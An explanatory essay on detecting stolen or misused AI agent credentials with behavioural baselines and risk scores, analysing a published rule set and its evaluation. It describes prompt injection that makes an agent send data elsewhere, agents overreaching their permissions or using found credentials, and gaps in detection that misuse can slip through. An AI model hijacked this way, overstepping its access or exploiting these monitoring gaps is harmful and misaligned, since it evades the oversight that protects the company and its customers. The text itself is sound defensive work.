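# Detecting misuse of AI agents' API credentials with behavioural baselines and risk scores

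## Behavioural baselines, risk scores and the credentials that agents hold

User and entity behaviour analytics (UEBA) detects intruders by learning what each account on a computer system normally does and flagging departures from it. Security teams use it mainly against attackers who sign in with a real employee's password. Such a sign-in passes every identity check, so only the behaviour that follows can expose the intruder. Companies now also run AI agents, programs in which a language model decides which services to call, and an agent needs keys or tokens to prove its identity to those services. Outsiders can steal these credentials, and an agent can misuse the ones it has. Much of UEBA relies on facts about people: a person works from a few places on a couple of devices, sleeps at night, and cannot cross an ocean in an hour. These facts may not hold for an agent, so it is unclear whether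 UEBA can detect the theft or misuse of an agent's credentials.

### From logs to alerts

UEBA uses logs, which a service can record each time an account signs in, opens a file or calls an API (application programming interface, through which programs make requests of each other). Each record typically includes the time, the account, the action, the caller's network address and the user-agent string, which identifies the client software and is unrelated to AI agents. From weeks or months of these records, the UEBA software builds a baseline of each account's usual hours, sources, resources and volumes. It then measures how far each new event or session departs from the baseline and combines the departures into a score. Simple systems calculate a weighted risk score by adding a fixed number of points for each rule triggered, while others use a statistical model to weight the departures. If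 the score passes a threshold, the software raises an alert, and an analyst decides whether to cut the account off.

Microsoft's *Advanced threat detection with User and Entity Behavior Analytics (UEBA)* describes how Microsoft Sentinel, a commercial product, does this. Sentinel keeps baselines for users, machines, network addresses and applications. It compares each event with the account's own past, the account's peers and the whole organisation, then scores the event from 0 to 10. It uses information such as security groups and mailing lists to find a person's peers, and stores the twenty closest. An agent is unlikely to be on a mailing list, so its natural peers are probably other agents built from the same template. Microsoft's audit logs record which template an agent came from.

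The idea is much older than the name, which the research firm Gartner coined in 2015. Dorothy Denning, an American computer scientist, set it out in 1987 in *An Intrusion-Detection Model*. She hypothesised that anyone exploiting a system's weaknesses would have to use the system abnormally, so abnormal patterns in its audit records would reveal the break-in. Her model kept a statistical profile of how each subject (usually a user) behaved towards each object (a file, a program, a device), compared new audit records with the profile, and wrote an anomaly record when they deviated from it.

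Signature detection, the rival approach to anomaly detection, looks for patterns already identified as attacks. Stefan Axelsson compares the two in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000). He notes that anomaly detection can catch previously unseen attacks and abuses of legitimate privilege that no written policy covers, but an attacker who moves slowly can train the system to accept illegitimate activity as normal.

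### Novelty and the z-score

Most baselines rely on two measures. One is novelty, which is true when a pairing, such as an account with a country or a key with an action, has never occurred before. Suppose an agent has used its key for three months only to list and read files in one storage folder, and today somebody uses that key to create a new user account. The key has never been used for that action before, so the novelty measure is true regardless of the hour or volume.

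The z-score handles quantities. It is today's value minus the mean of past values, divided by their standard deviation, which is a measure of how much the values usually vary:

z = (x − μ) / σ

If an agent reads an average of 200 customer records a day, with a standard deviation of 20, a day with 290 reads has a z-score of (290 − 200) / 20 = 4.5. If daily counts followed a bell curve, a value that high would occur on about three days in a million. For an agent with the same average but a standard deviation of 100, 290 reads give an unremarkable z-score of 0.9. A thief using the steadier agent's key can therefore read far fewer extra records before the count looks unusual. But agents' counts may not follow a bell curve. One unusual user request can triple a day's work, so a high z-score may only reflect a large request.

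"Never before" always means "not within the stored history". According to Microsoft's reference list for Sentinel, the software looks back 180 days for an action or a resource, 90 for a country and 30 for a device, a browser or an internet provider. An agent that runs one job each quarter from the same machine would therefore appear to be using a new device every time, though its action would look familiar. For a new account, nearly every action is a first. Sentinel typically needs 7 to 14 days of steady records before its baselines are usable, and some agents will not exist that long.

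A single first-time event means little, so a Microsoft post on monitoring Amazon's cloud advises analysts to look for several at once. In one example, an attacker with a developer's access keys creates a hidden user account for later use. Each call is valid by itself, but together they show a first connection from a country, client software that is rare in the organisation, and an action rare both for this user and for everyone else.

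The post also lists legitimate automation among the common false alarms, because automated accounts may act infrequently or from new infrastructure. Microsoft's remedy is to exclude accounts used only for automation, after checking them, and only for particular types of activity. This works tolerably for a nightly backup, but a team needs to watch an agent's account even if it would like to exclude it.

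### What an agent is, and what it carries

*Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a white paper for the OpenID Foundation, which develops sign-in standards, defines agents as software that uses language models to interact with external resources. Ordinary software follows predetermined instructions, whereas an agent acts on decisions that the model makes as it runs, so its behaviour can differ from one run to the next. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes the steps an agent follows. The agent takes in instructions, uses them to fetch further material, processes the results, perhaps acts, and returns a response. It may repeat these steps several times. A one-sentence request from a user can therefore produce dozens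 of log records, and the same request can produce different records the next day.

The simplest agent credential is an API key, a long random string that the agent sends with each request. The service accepts the key from anyone who sends it, often until someone revokes it. OAuth, a standard for letting one application act in another without a password, uses two tokens. The agent sends the access token with each request. This token grants a defined set of permissions and soon expires. The refresh token lasts longer and lets the agent obtain new access tokens, which it may need because, as South notes, a long task can outlast the access token it began with. A thief with a working refresh token may also be able to keep using the service after the first access token expires. OAuth is also the main method of authorisation in the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models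 to tools.

Other agents run under a service account, which is an account in the company's directory that belongs to software, and authenticate with a key, a password or a certificate. On the large cloud platforms, an agent can instead get temporary credentials. On Amazon's cloud, the agent assumes a role, which is a named set of permissions, and receives keys that expire after a set time.

Most of these are bearer credentials, which anyone with a copy can use. Tying a token to a cryptographic key on the client's side makes a copied token useless alone, and South describes ways to do this as part of a security profile for bank transfers and other high-risk transactions. Short lifetimes also limit the damage from theft, but a credential that lasts an hour has too little history to provide a useful baseline. The baseline must instead use the history of the agent or role, and the log must record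 which one each short-lived credential stood for.

### Whose name goes into the log

An agent can sign in as itself, with permissions that an administrator granted to it, or it can have delegated access and act with a particular user's permissions, as an assistant does when it reads that user's mail. This determines whether there is any separate agent behaviour to learn. With delegated access, according to South, services often log the agent's calls in a form that is indistinguishable from the user's own actions. The user and the agent then share one baseline. If the agent reads mail in bursts at three in the morning, the bursts either set off alerts about an employee who is asleep or become part of her account's baseline, which makes a later intruder harder to detect.

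According to *AI Identity* (2026), a study of standards for agents, unmodified OAuth leads developers either to have the agent replay the user's own token or to hand out static API keys with broad permissions. Token exchange addresses this problem. The agent presents its own credential together with the user's token, and the authorisation server issues a new token with separate fields for the user and the agent acting on the user's behalf. If a service logs both fields, its operators can build a baseline for each combination of user and agent.

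Microsoft's identity service, Entra, splits sign-in records across four logs: interactive sign-ins by users, sign-ins that software makes on a user's behalf, sign-ins by service principals (the accounts of applications) and sign-ins by managed identities (accounts whose credentials the cloud manages). Agents with delegated access mostly appear in the second log, and agents that sign in as themselves mostly appear in the service-principal log, though Microsoft cautions that they might appear in any of the four. A field in the record shows whether the caller was an agent and, if so, what type. Detection that reads only the interactive log, the traditional source for rules about human sessions, will miss most of this traffic.

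Sign-in logs also don't show what an agent did after signing in. Those actions are in the logs of the service it called, such as CloudTrail, Amazon's record of calls to its cloud. An agent with a plain API key may never sign in, in which case the service's request log is the only evidence.

To build a baseline for each agent, a company must be able to tell its agents apart and monitor what they do. Pogorelec (2026), in *AI agent API security hasn't caught up with agents already running*, reports on a survey by Postman, a maker of API tools, of nearly 9,000 developers, architects and executives. A quarter of the organisations have agents calling their APIs in production. About a third give every agent its own identity, while three in ten let agents use the same credentials as any other API client. Fewer than a quarter keep a list of their agents or monitor what they do.

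Better-organised companies have this problem too. Among companies that design their APIs before the software around them, and that are more likely to keep inventories, 43.2% let agents share ordinary credentials, compared with 23.0% of other companies. The first group runs many more agents, which may explain the difference. The survey shows only a correlation, and respondents in the first group are more often executives, who may not know what their teams do. Still, when an agent and six scripts share one key, the baseline describes the combined behaviour of all seven, and statistical analysis cannot separate them afterwards.

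Official guidance is at an early stage. Booth and colleagues list as areas to explore how access systems can tell agents from people and how logs can tie an action to the software that took it. The NIST centre responsible has since released a summary of the comments it received, and NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, the project's page, still invites more. (SI, for "super intelligence", here means AI.)

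### Three kinds of misuse

With a stolen credential, an outsider copies the agent's key or token and uses it from their own software. This is the closest match to the case security teams developed UEBA for. The request comes from a new network address, perhaps in a new country or from a new provider, and often has a new user-agent string. The thief does not know the agent's routine and may list everything the key can reach, which adds new actions and a jump in volume. Some of these signs are easy to remove. A new user-agent string is evidence of a change, but a familiar one is very weak evidence that the agent sent the request, because the caller writes the string and can copy the agent's.

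In a prompt injection attack, instructions planted in what an agent reads make it work for someone else, while it still runs on its usual machine with its usual credential. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) traces the weakness to the way agents form their plans, from text that mixes instructions with outside material. A retrieved document may properly supply facts for a report, but it has no authority to approve sending the report elsewhere, and the agent may act as if it had. In the logs, the address, machine and client software stay the same. The attack can change only which files the agent uses, how many, in what order, and who receives them. If planted text makes a mail assistant forward an invoice to a stranger, "send mail" is an ordinary action and only the recipient is new, so a log that omits recipients contains no trace of the attack.

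An agent can overreach without an attacker's involvement, either by using a credential it holds to go beyond its task or by picking up one that nobody gave it. Respondents to the Postman survey worried most about this kind of overreach, in which an agent accesses data or endpoints without authorisation. Zhou and Zhang explain why permissions alone are not enough. The plan is often incomplete when a user hands over a task, and the agent may discover a resource or change tools partway through. Different routes to the same goal use different resources, and permission for one route does not necessarily cover another.

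When an agent uses its own credentials, new behaviour is weak evidence of misuse. An agent that opens a salary file for the first time may be overreaching or may have a new assignment, and the records can be identical in both cases. New behaviour is stronger evidence when an agent uses a credential it has found. That credential has its own history, in which the agent's machine is a new source, so the event looks much like theft.

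### Why most alerts are false

Detecting a departure is only half the difficulty, because legitimate accounts depart from their baselines too, and there are many more of them. Take a company with 100,000 agent sessions a day, of which 10 are misuse. Give its detector a recall of 98%, meaning that it flags 98% of the misuse, and a false-positive rate of 1%, meaning that it wrongly flags 1% of the legitimate sessions. An average day then looks like this:

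| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse | 9.8 | 0.2 | 10 |
| Legitimate | 999.9 | 98,990.1 | 99,990 |

There are about 10 true alerts and 1,000 false ones, so just under 1% of alerts are real (9.8 / (9.8 + 999.9)).

Axelsson made this argument, starting with a medical test that is 99% accurate for a disease that affects one person in 10,000. Somebody who tests positive still has only about a 1% chance of being ill. People who judge by the test's accuracy and forget how rare the disease is commit the base-rate fallacy. He then applied the argument to a small computer installation with a million audit records and two intrusions a day, each intrusion leaving ten records. Even a detector that missed nothing would need a false-alarm rate of about one in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be real.

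Lowering the false-positive rate therefore increases the share of alerts that are real far more than improving recall does. In the company with 100,000 sessions, perfect recall would raise that share only from 0.97% to 0.99%. A false-positive rate of 0.1% would raise it to about 9%, and a rate of 0.01% would raise it to about half. Axelsson doubted that even half would satisfy the people reading the alarms. Studies of operators in power stations and paper mills suggested that most would have stopped trusting a device by the time half its alarms were false, although nobody had run such experiments on intrusion detection. For this reason, a practical comparison of detectors sets an alert budget, the number of false alarms that analysts can examine in a day, and measures how much misuse each detector finds within it.

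Axelsson conceded that his figures might not apply to anomaly detection, where the aim is often to tell one user from another and an intruder leaves evidence in more than one event. The balance of true and false alerts also depends heavily on the unit being counted. Suppose the 100,000 sessions come from 500 agents, ten of them misused, and the detector gives one verdict per agent per day. With the same recall and false-positive rate, it raises about 10 true alerts and 5 false ones. But a 1% false-positive rate per agent-day is much harder to achieve than a 1% rate per session. An agent with 200 legitimate sessions in a day, each with an independent 1% chance of a false flag, has an 87% chance of being falsely flagged at least once that day.

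The usual way to reduce false alerts is to combine signals. If two flags each fire on 1% of legitimate sessions and are independent, both fire together on 0.01%. At that rate, half the alerts in the example would be real. But independence is doubtful. When an engineer moves an agent to a data centre abroad, the new country, provider and machine all appear in the same minute, and a score that adds them up counts one harmless event three times.

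## A published rule set for human sessions, applied to an agent

Whether a score counts one harmless event three times depends on its rules and weights, which vendors seldom publish in full. *Trackly* (Haque, Rahman and Sarker, 2026) gives both for the monitoring service of the same name, which is built for online shops and other web applications. A script in the customer's web pages records sessions, page views and purchases, and the service applies seven rules to detect signs that somebody else has taken over an account. The developers designed it for people using browsers and had not yet tested it on real attacks, but its rules resemble those in much larger products, and anyone can work out a score by hand.

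### Seven rules and a sum

Each rule that fires adds a fixed number of points:

| Rule | Condition | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Impossible travel | Implied speed between consecutive sessions above 1,000 km/h | 0.4 |
| New device | Fingerprint absent from the user's last 10 sessions | 0.3 |
| Shared address | More than 3 accounts on one IP address within a short time | 0.3 |
| New country | Country "not present in ≥80%" of the last 10 sessions | 0.2 |
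| Rapid actions | More than 50 actions in under 60 seconds | 0.2 |
| VPN or proxy | Address belongs to a known relay service | 0.1 |
| Unusual hour | Login outside the user's typical hours | 0.1 |

A score below 0.3 leads only to normal monitoring. From 0.3, Trackly logs the session and raises an alert. From 0.5, it marks the session as suspicious and alerts the administrators immediately. A session that triggered all seven rules would score 1.6.

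The fingerprint in the device rule is a code that Trackly calculates from details such as the browser version, screen size and installed fonts. A person's laptop usually gives the same fingerprint from day to day, so an unfamiliar one is worth noticing.

The country rule can be read in two ways. A strict version would fire unless the current session's country appears in at least eight of the last ten sessions, while a lenient version would fire only if that country is missing from at least eight of them. The difference hardly matters for a person who always works in one country, but an agent that splits its sessions evenly between two countries would trigger the strict version every time and the lenient version never.

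For the travel rule, Trackly looks up the latitude φ and longitude λ of each session's IP address. It then calculates the shortest distance d over the earth's surface with the haversine formula, where R is the earth's radius of 6,371 km:

a = sin²((φ₂ − φ₁) / 2) + cos φ₁ · cos φ₂ · sin²((λ₂ − λ₁) / 2)

d = 2R · arcsin(√a)

Between northern Virginia (39.0° N, 77.5° W) and Frankfurt (50.1° N, 8.7° E), a is about 0.242 and d is about 6,500 km. Trackly divides this distance by the time from the last logout to the new login. Somebody who logs out in Virginia and logs in from Frankfurt eight hours later has an implied speed of about 810 km/h, which is possible by airliner. If the gap is six hours, the speed is about 1,080 km/h and the rule fires. The limit is a little above the 800–950 km/h of commercial jets to allow for errors in the location lookup.

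That margin helps little when the time between events is short. An apparent move of 17 km one minute after a logout exceeds 1,000 km/h, and a geolocation lookup can easily put an IP address in the wrong town. Datadog's *Impossible travel event observed from 1Password user*, a detection rule for a password manager, has the same speed limit but also requires a distance of more than 500 km.

### Easy to read, easy to count twice

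An additive score is easy to explain. A score of 0.7 might consist of 0.4 for travel and 0.3 for a new device, and an analyst can check both facts in the log and ask the account's owner about them. If corporate VPNs cause too many alerts, the team can lower one weight and work out exactly which sessions that will affect.

The disadvantage is that the score is coarse. Every Trackly score is a multiple of 0.1, so raising the alert threshold from 0.3 to 0.4 would stop alerts for every session whose only unusual feature is a new device. Wiefling, Jørgensen and colleagues (2022), in *Pump Up Password Security!*, found a similar weakness in data on 31.3 million login attempts by 3.3 million users of a telecommunications company's online service. One simple score only checked for exact matches with the user's past logins. It stopped 96% of modelled attackers who used VPNs, but a tiny change in the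 threshold reduced this to 53%.

A second model hardly changed. For each feature, it divides how often a value occurs among all users by how often it occurs for this user, then multiplies the ratios across features. If 5% of all logins come from Frankfurt but half of one agent's do, the ratio is 0.1, so a Frankfurt login lowers that agent's risk score.

Adding points makes sense only when the rules provide separate evidence, but Trackly gets the country, the coordinates and the VPN flag by looking up the same IP address. Suppose an employee in London switches on the company's VPN and her traffic appears to come from New York. She gets 0.2 for a new country, 0.4 for impossible travel and 0.1 for the VPN, a total of 0.7. That puts her in the highest alert band, though she has changed only one setting. A thief who uses her password on a new laptop in London gets only 0.3.

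Login risk models can avoid this problem. Wiefling and colleagues treat the address, its network and its country as parts of one feature, with weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. In *Risk-Based Authentication for OpenStack* (2023), an implementation for cloud software, the score for an unseen address falls back on the history of the internet provider's network, so a new address on a familiar network looks only mildly unusual. Trackly could get part of the benefit by counting only the largest of the three penalties. The employee would then score 0.4, which would still cause an alert, but not an urgent one.

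### What the evaluation measured

Haque and colleagues tested their rules on synthetic data and reported 98.1% accuracy, 97.75% recall and a false-positive rate of 2.25%. The detailed results, with each rule's points added for comparison, are:

| Injected anomaly | Points from that rule | Injected | Detected | "False positives" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New device | 0.3 | 500 | 492 | 8 |
| New country | 0.2 | 400 | 397 | 3 |
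| Impossible travel | 0.4 | 300 | 298 | 2 |
| VPN or proxy | 0.1 | 350 | 332 | 18 |
| Rapid actions | 0.2 | 200 | 188 | 12 |
| Several at once | Varies | 250 | 248 | 2 |
| Total | | 2,000 | 1,955 | 45 |

In every row, the detections and the "false positives" add up to the number of anomalies injected. False positives come from legitimate sessions, so there is no reason for the two to add up this way. The last column looks like a count of missed anomalies. The reported false-positive rate of 2.25% is exactly the 45 "false positives" divided by the 2,000 injected anomalies, and the reported recall is the 1,955 detections divided by the same 2,000. The developers attribute the 18 in the VPN row to legitimate corporate VPNs in the test data. But if the 350 VPN sessions included 18 legitimate ones, the detector caught all the others, and the reported recall is too low.

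The evaluation does not give the number of legitimate sessions, which is needed to calculate a real false-positive rate. Its row for normal behaviour contains only zeros, and the accuracy figure alone does not give the number either. If there were 45 misses and 45 false positives, 98.1% accuracy would imply roughly 4,700 sessions, of which 2,700 were normal, and a false-positive rate of about 1.6%.

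A separate demonstration of the dashboard gives a better idea of the workload. In a simulated week, Trackly marked 312 of 4,826 sessions (6.5%) as suspicious, mostly because of new devices or countries. The developers do not say how many of these were attacks. At that rate, the company in the earlier example, with 100,000 agent sessions a day and 10 cases of misuse, would get about 6,500 alerts a day, of which at most 10 could be real.

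A new country, a VPN or a burst of actions does not earn enough points to reach 0.3 on its own, yet the table lists 917 Trackly detections in those three rows. Unless the injected sessions also triggered other rules, the table seems to count rules that fired rather than alerts an analyst would see. Without those 917 detections, 1,038 alerts remain for 2,000 anomalies, a recall of about 52%.

Haque and colleagues also used the rules to define the anomalies. An injected burst has more than 50 actions in under 60 seconds, which is the same condition as in the rule. The test therefore mainly checks that the software applies its own definitions, and it gives no evidence of whether thieves behave this way. No row covers shared addresses or unusual hours.

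A similar study, *An AI Security Agent for University ACMIS* (Walusimbi and Ssentongo, 2026), tested static rules that, unlike Trackly's, kept no history across sessions. It simulated 147,922 sessions on a university's records system and scored detectors by F1, which combines recall with the share of alerts that are real and runs from 0 to 1. A learned model averaged 0.966 across nine kinds of attack, and the static rules averaged 0.156. Without a history, the static rules could not calculate travel speeds, so they scored zero on impossible travel.

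### A legitimate agent that outscores a thief

Suppose a company's agent matches invoices to payments. Its sessions alternate between cloud regions in Virginia and Frankfurt. Each session lasts five minutes, and the next starts ten minutes later. Every session runs in a fresh container, a disposable software environment. The agent makes more than 50 API calls a minute, and its traffic leaves through an IP address it shares with four other agents.

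A thief copies the agent's key and uses it from a rented server in the Frankfurt region. The thief makes only a few calls a minute from an address that no other account uses. With the lenient version of the country rule, Trackly's points are:

| Rule | Legitimate agent | Thief, just after a Frankfurt session | Thief, just after a Virginia session |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impossible travel | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 |
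| New device | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Shared address | 0.3 | 0 | 0 |
| Rapid actions | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| New country | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| VPN or proxy | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Unusual hour | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Total** | **1.2** | **0.3** | **0.7** |

The agent covers 6,500 km in ten minutes, an implied speed of 39,000 km/h, so the travel rule fires on every session. The strict country rule would add 0.2 to all three totals and leave their order unchanged.

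The thief's session triggers an alert, but so does every legitimate session, and the legitimate ones get higher risk scores. Raising the threshold cannot help, because any threshold high enough to stop the alerts on legitimate sessions would also stop the alert on the thief's. The team would probably exclude the agent's account from the rules, and the theft would then trigger no alert.

These totals assume that the fingerprint includes something that changes with each container, such as a machine identifier. If the fingerprint covers only the client software, the agent's total falls to 0.9. A thief who copies that software's details scores 0 or 0.4, depending on where the last session took place.

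The score depends on how the company runs its agent. An agent on one permanent server in Virginia, with its own address and 20 calls a minute, would normally score 0. If a thief used its key from Frankfurt an hour after its last session, the new device, new country and impossible travel would add up to a score of 0.9. Trackly's rules suit this agent fairly well because it normally connects from one device in one place, as a person working at a desk does.

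### One body in one place

The travel rule relies on a person being in only one place at a time. Even for people, the network address is an unreliable guide to location. Microsoft describes a travelling employee whose phone switches between local Wi-Fi and a roaming connection that appears to come from home, on another continent. Its software therefore stores recent visits to each country, with the user-agent strings and internet providers seen there, and compares new events with those visits. Its Microsoft Entra detection for atypical travel also ignores VPNs and places that colleagues regularly use.

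An agent can run in two regions at once, so a high implied travel speed is no evidence that two parties hold its key. Vendors have adjusted their rules accordingly. In September 2025 Datadog excluded service accounts and corporate VPNs from its 1Password travel rule to reduce false positives. Palo Alto Networks' rule *Impossible travel by a cloud identity*, which has a 30-day training period, assigns a severity of only "Informational", or "Low" if the identity is itself unusual.

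A more suitable rule for agents would compare each call with a list of expected origins. The company decides where its agents run, so it can take the regions, networks and outgoing addresses from its own configuration without waiting to learn them. A call from anywhere else would count as unusual even if the implied travel speed were low. Some cloud monitoring services already check for temporary credentials being used away from the machine that received them.

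A learned version is also possible. Google Cloud's *Persistence* finding for new geography covers service accounts as well as people. In its example, an account that usually connects from the United States connects from Belgium for the first time in 30 days. The finding has low severity. Google Cloud also lists a similar detection specifically for AI services.

The country and VPN rules fit into the same check. People usually connect through a home, office or mobile provider, so a VPN is mildly unusual. A cloud agent connects from a data centre, and some lookup services may label data-centre addresses as proxies. For that agent, a home broadband address would be much more unusual than an address labelled as a proxy.

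Ghantasala, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Security Threats from Logon Data*, supplement yes-or-no novelty with a measure of rarity. If an account has N events in its history, n of them with a given value, and K distinct values have occurred, the rarity is:

−log((n + 1) / (N + K))

If an agent has 1,000 sessions, half in Virginia and half in Frankfurt, each region has a rarity of about 0.7, using natural logarithms, and a country it has never used has a rarity of about 6.9. The measure handles the two-region agent without a special exception, but a thief using the agent's credentials from Frankfurt also gets a rarity of about 0.7.

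A list of exact addresses would catch that thief, because the rented server has a different address from the agent's. This works only if the company sends its agents' traffic through fixed addresses and keeps the list current. The list would miss a thief who has broken into the company's own network. No address list can detect a hijacked agent or overreach when the agent stays on its usual machine.

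### A device that lasts

An agent's machine may last only minutes, whereas people keep a laptop for years. AWS's *Use isolated sessions for agents* describes an Amazon cloud service that gives each user session its own small virtual machine, then deletes the machine and clears its memory. It ends a session after 15 minutes of inactivity or 8 hours in total. The coding agent in GitHub's *Copilot coding agent now supports self-hosted runners* (2025) also works in a temporary environment. A fingerprint that includes the machine's identity will therefore be new in every session, and one that depends on screen size and fonts may not exist.

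Trackly's memory of ten sessions is also far too short for a busy agent. In its simulated week, users had about one session on each day they were active, so ten sessions would cover about ten active days. The invoice agent gets through ten sessions in two and a half hours. Microsoft's atypical-travel detection ends its learning period after 14 days or 10 logins, whichever comes first. For the invoice agent, that period would end the morning it began, before any weekly or monthly job had run. An agent's history needs a minimum length in days as well as a minimum number of sessions.

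A short session history also makes it easy for a thief's server to pass as a known device. Once Trackly has recorded one session from that server, the device rule will not fire for it again until ten other sessions have replaced that one. Ghantasala and colleagues instead propose keeping flagged events out of the baseline until somebody has resolved them.

For an agent, the nearest substitute for a known device is known client software. Google Cloud's *Persistence* finding for new user agents reports a service account whose user-agent string is unfamiliar, and its example uses a 30-day baseline. This should work when an agent's software changes rarely. In *Developer Experience with AI Coding Agents* (2026), coding agents fetched web pages with the same user-agent strings and headers in all three trials. Three trials cannot show what happens after a software update, which might make every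 copy of an agent look new on the same day.

Section 1's objection to user-agent strings still applies, since a thief can copy one. Imitating the way a client opens an encrypted connection takes more effort. The client sends a list of encryption methods and options, which a service can turn into a TLS fingerprint (TLS is the protocol that encrypts web traffic). Kang, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Agent Are You?*, combined these fingerprints with web headers, request timing, and mouse and keyboard behaviour on a test website. Their classifier distinguished six web agents, human visitors and ordinary crawlers with 100% accuracy.

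That experiment identified software, though, not the credential holder. Different programs can share a TLS fingerprint. Anthropic's and Google's agents had almost identical network settings, so Kang and colleagues needed mouse and keyboard behaviour to tell them apart. A service that receives only API calls doesn't receive that data. And if the company uses an open-source agent, a thief can install the same version and produce the same fingerprint. A known-client rule is therefore most useful against thieves who use undisguised scripts of their own.

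### Logging in and out

Trackly measures travel time from the last logout, but an agent's session may have no clear end. *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads* (Chang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) analysed 35,037 sessions of a deployed coding agent over 24 hours. The median session spent 20% of its lifetime running the model or its tools. The rest of the time, the agent might be waiting for a person's approval, another agent's result or a new instruction. Most pauses lasted between 1 and 10 minutes, and some lasted overnight.

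With a plain API key, there may be no login or logout event either, so the monitoring software would have to infer the end of a session from a gap in requests. A five-minute limit would split many of these coding sessions, while a limit of several hours would merge separate tasks.

Overlapping sessions cause a more serious problem. Suppose an agent starts a session in Virginia at 9:00 and another in Frankfurt at 9:10, and the Virginia session ends at 9:30. When the Frankfurt session starts, the Virginia session has no logout time yet. If the software uses the last completed session instead, it may compare Frankfurt with a place the agent left hours earlier. If it calculates the speed later from the finished records, the travel time is minus 20 minutes and the speed is about −19,500 km/h. That is not above 1,000 km/h, so a literal version of the rule does not fire. The rule can therefore miss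 the clearest case of one credential being used in two places at once.

Comparing consecutive log entries, as Datadog does, avoids the need for logouts. For agents, comparing the number of sessions open at the same time with the number the company expects would be more informative. AWS gives each agent session an identifier and marks it as active, idle or terminated. If the company's platform has three sessions open and a service receives calls from four, at least one needs an explanation. This comparison could expose a thief in Frankfurt whose address and software look normal.

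The comparison works only if each call carries a session identifier that a thief cannot invent or copy, or if the company can match calls to sessions in some other way. Matching them would be much harder if several agents shared one key. A hijacked agent would still pass the comparison because its session is genuine.

### Human speed and working hours

Trackly treats more than 50 actions in a minute as a sign of a bot. An agent's account is meant to be used by a bot, so this rule does not distinguish the account's own agent from another bot using its credentials. Many agents are also slower than the rule's designers might expect. Zhu, Jacob and colleagues (2026), in *TraceLab*, collected about 4,300 sessions from 43 developers who used the coding agents Claude Code and Codex. A request took 4.3 minutes on average and involved 10.8 tool calls, or about 2.5 a minute. The simulated users on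 Trackly's dashboard averaged 12.8 actions in four and a half minutes, or about 2.8 a minute.

Most of the coding agents' tool calls ran commands or read and edited files, so many never reached an outside service. At the average rate, 20 agents would have to work simultaneously on one account to make 50 calls a minute. A single agent could also exceed the limit by running a script, since one tool call can start a loop that sends hundreds of API requests. The invoice agent could plausibly trigger the rule in either way, but not every agent would.

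A more reliable difference between agents and people is agents' lack of pauses. *Human-Less LLM Serving* (2026) cites request records in which the median gap between an agent's requests to its language model is near zero, compared with 2–5 seconds when people use a model interactively. The agent's software sends the next request as soon as it has processed the last response, though each response may take a while. This helps distinguish an agent from a person, but not necessarily from a thief's script, which may not pause either.

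A better volume rule compares an agent with its own usual volume, for similar tasks where possible. The limit must allow for a few very large jobs. In Zhu and colleagues' data, the median request used 2 tool calls, but one request in ten used 30 or more and one in a hundred used 113 or more. A limit of a few times the median would therefore cause frequent false alerts.

Ghantasala and colleagues set the threshold from the alert budget. If analysts can examine 10 alerts a day and there are 100,000 sessions, the threshold is the score that only 0.01% of recent sessions exceeded. This keeps the workload manageable, but exceeding the threshold doesn't show that a session involves misuse. A thief who reads a few records an hour will probably stay below any volume threshold.

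The hour rule has the opposite fault to the speed rule. It never fires for an agent that works round the clock, because every hour is typical. Measuring how rare each hour is does not help, because each accounts for about one twenty-fourth of the agent's history. The rule is still somewhat useful for an agent that acts only when office staff ask it to, provided it has no overnight jobs.

For other agents, the company could check whether a call belongs to an open task. Chang and colleagues suggest that agent software should report a "waiting" state, so that operators can free memory during pauses. The company could also use this state to detect misuse. If an agent's only open session is waiting for a manager's approval, a call with its key is suspicious at any hour. The check would miss a thief who uses the key while the agent is working. It would also usually miss a hijacked agent, which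 would normally act during a genuine task.

### One account per address

The shared-address rule is meant to detect one person operating several accounts, perhaps with a list of stolen passwords. Offices and universities already trigger it falsely, because hundreds of people may share one outgoing address. Agents trigger it even more regularly when a company sends all their traffic through one gateway. The rule gives every agent behind the gateway 0.3 points, which is enough to cause an alert on its own.

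Ghantasala and colleagues use a more useful measure, the share of accounts for which the address is new. That share is zero when five agents have used the same gateway for months, and 100% when somebody tries five stolen keys from a rented server. They combine it with the number of accounts, the share of failed attempts and the regularity of the timing, and measure these over both an hour and a day to catch slow attempts. For agents, regular timing is weak evidence of misuse because scheduled jobs have it too.

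A company that moves its gateway will produce the same pattern as a thief with many keys, unless it updates the expected origins first. A thief with a single key has no reason to share an address, so this check will not detect the theft.

### Usual calls and resources

None of Trackly's seven rules depends on which actions a session performs. Trackly records page views and purchases, but its rules use only their number and timing. This omission is serious for agents. If planted instructions make the invoice agent send customer records to a stranger, its location, client software and speed can all stay the same, in which case the score remains 1.2, the same as for legitimate work.

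An agent's baseline therefore needs to record which API functions it usually calls, which folders or tables it reads, and where it sends data. Google Cloud's detections for AI services include one for a new API method. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) proposes similar baselines for non-human identities, covering new connections between services, new destinations for outgoing data and new readers of a dataset. The invoice agent should rarely need to create a user account or read a payroll file, so either event would stand out even if it came from the right address.

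A narrow agent is easier to monitor this way than a general assistant, which will keep making new calls if users can ask it for anything. Changing the model may also change how an agent performs the same task, and Zhu and colleagues found 23 models in use over roughly eight months. The rule will still miss an agent that misuses familiar calls on familiar data, such as one that reads its usual invoices for someone who shouldn't see them.

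Short-lived agents need a baseline before they have much history. Ghantasala and colleagues blend an account's baseline with that of its category. The account's own share is n / (n + κ), where n is the number of its past events and κ is a number the team chooses. With κ = 20, an agent with 5 past events would take 20% of its baseline from its own history and 80% from its category. With 180 events, its own share would be 90%. The method depends on the other agents in the category being legitimate and doing similar work. If an attacker had planted the same instructions in material they all read, the misuse would match the category's baseline and look normal.

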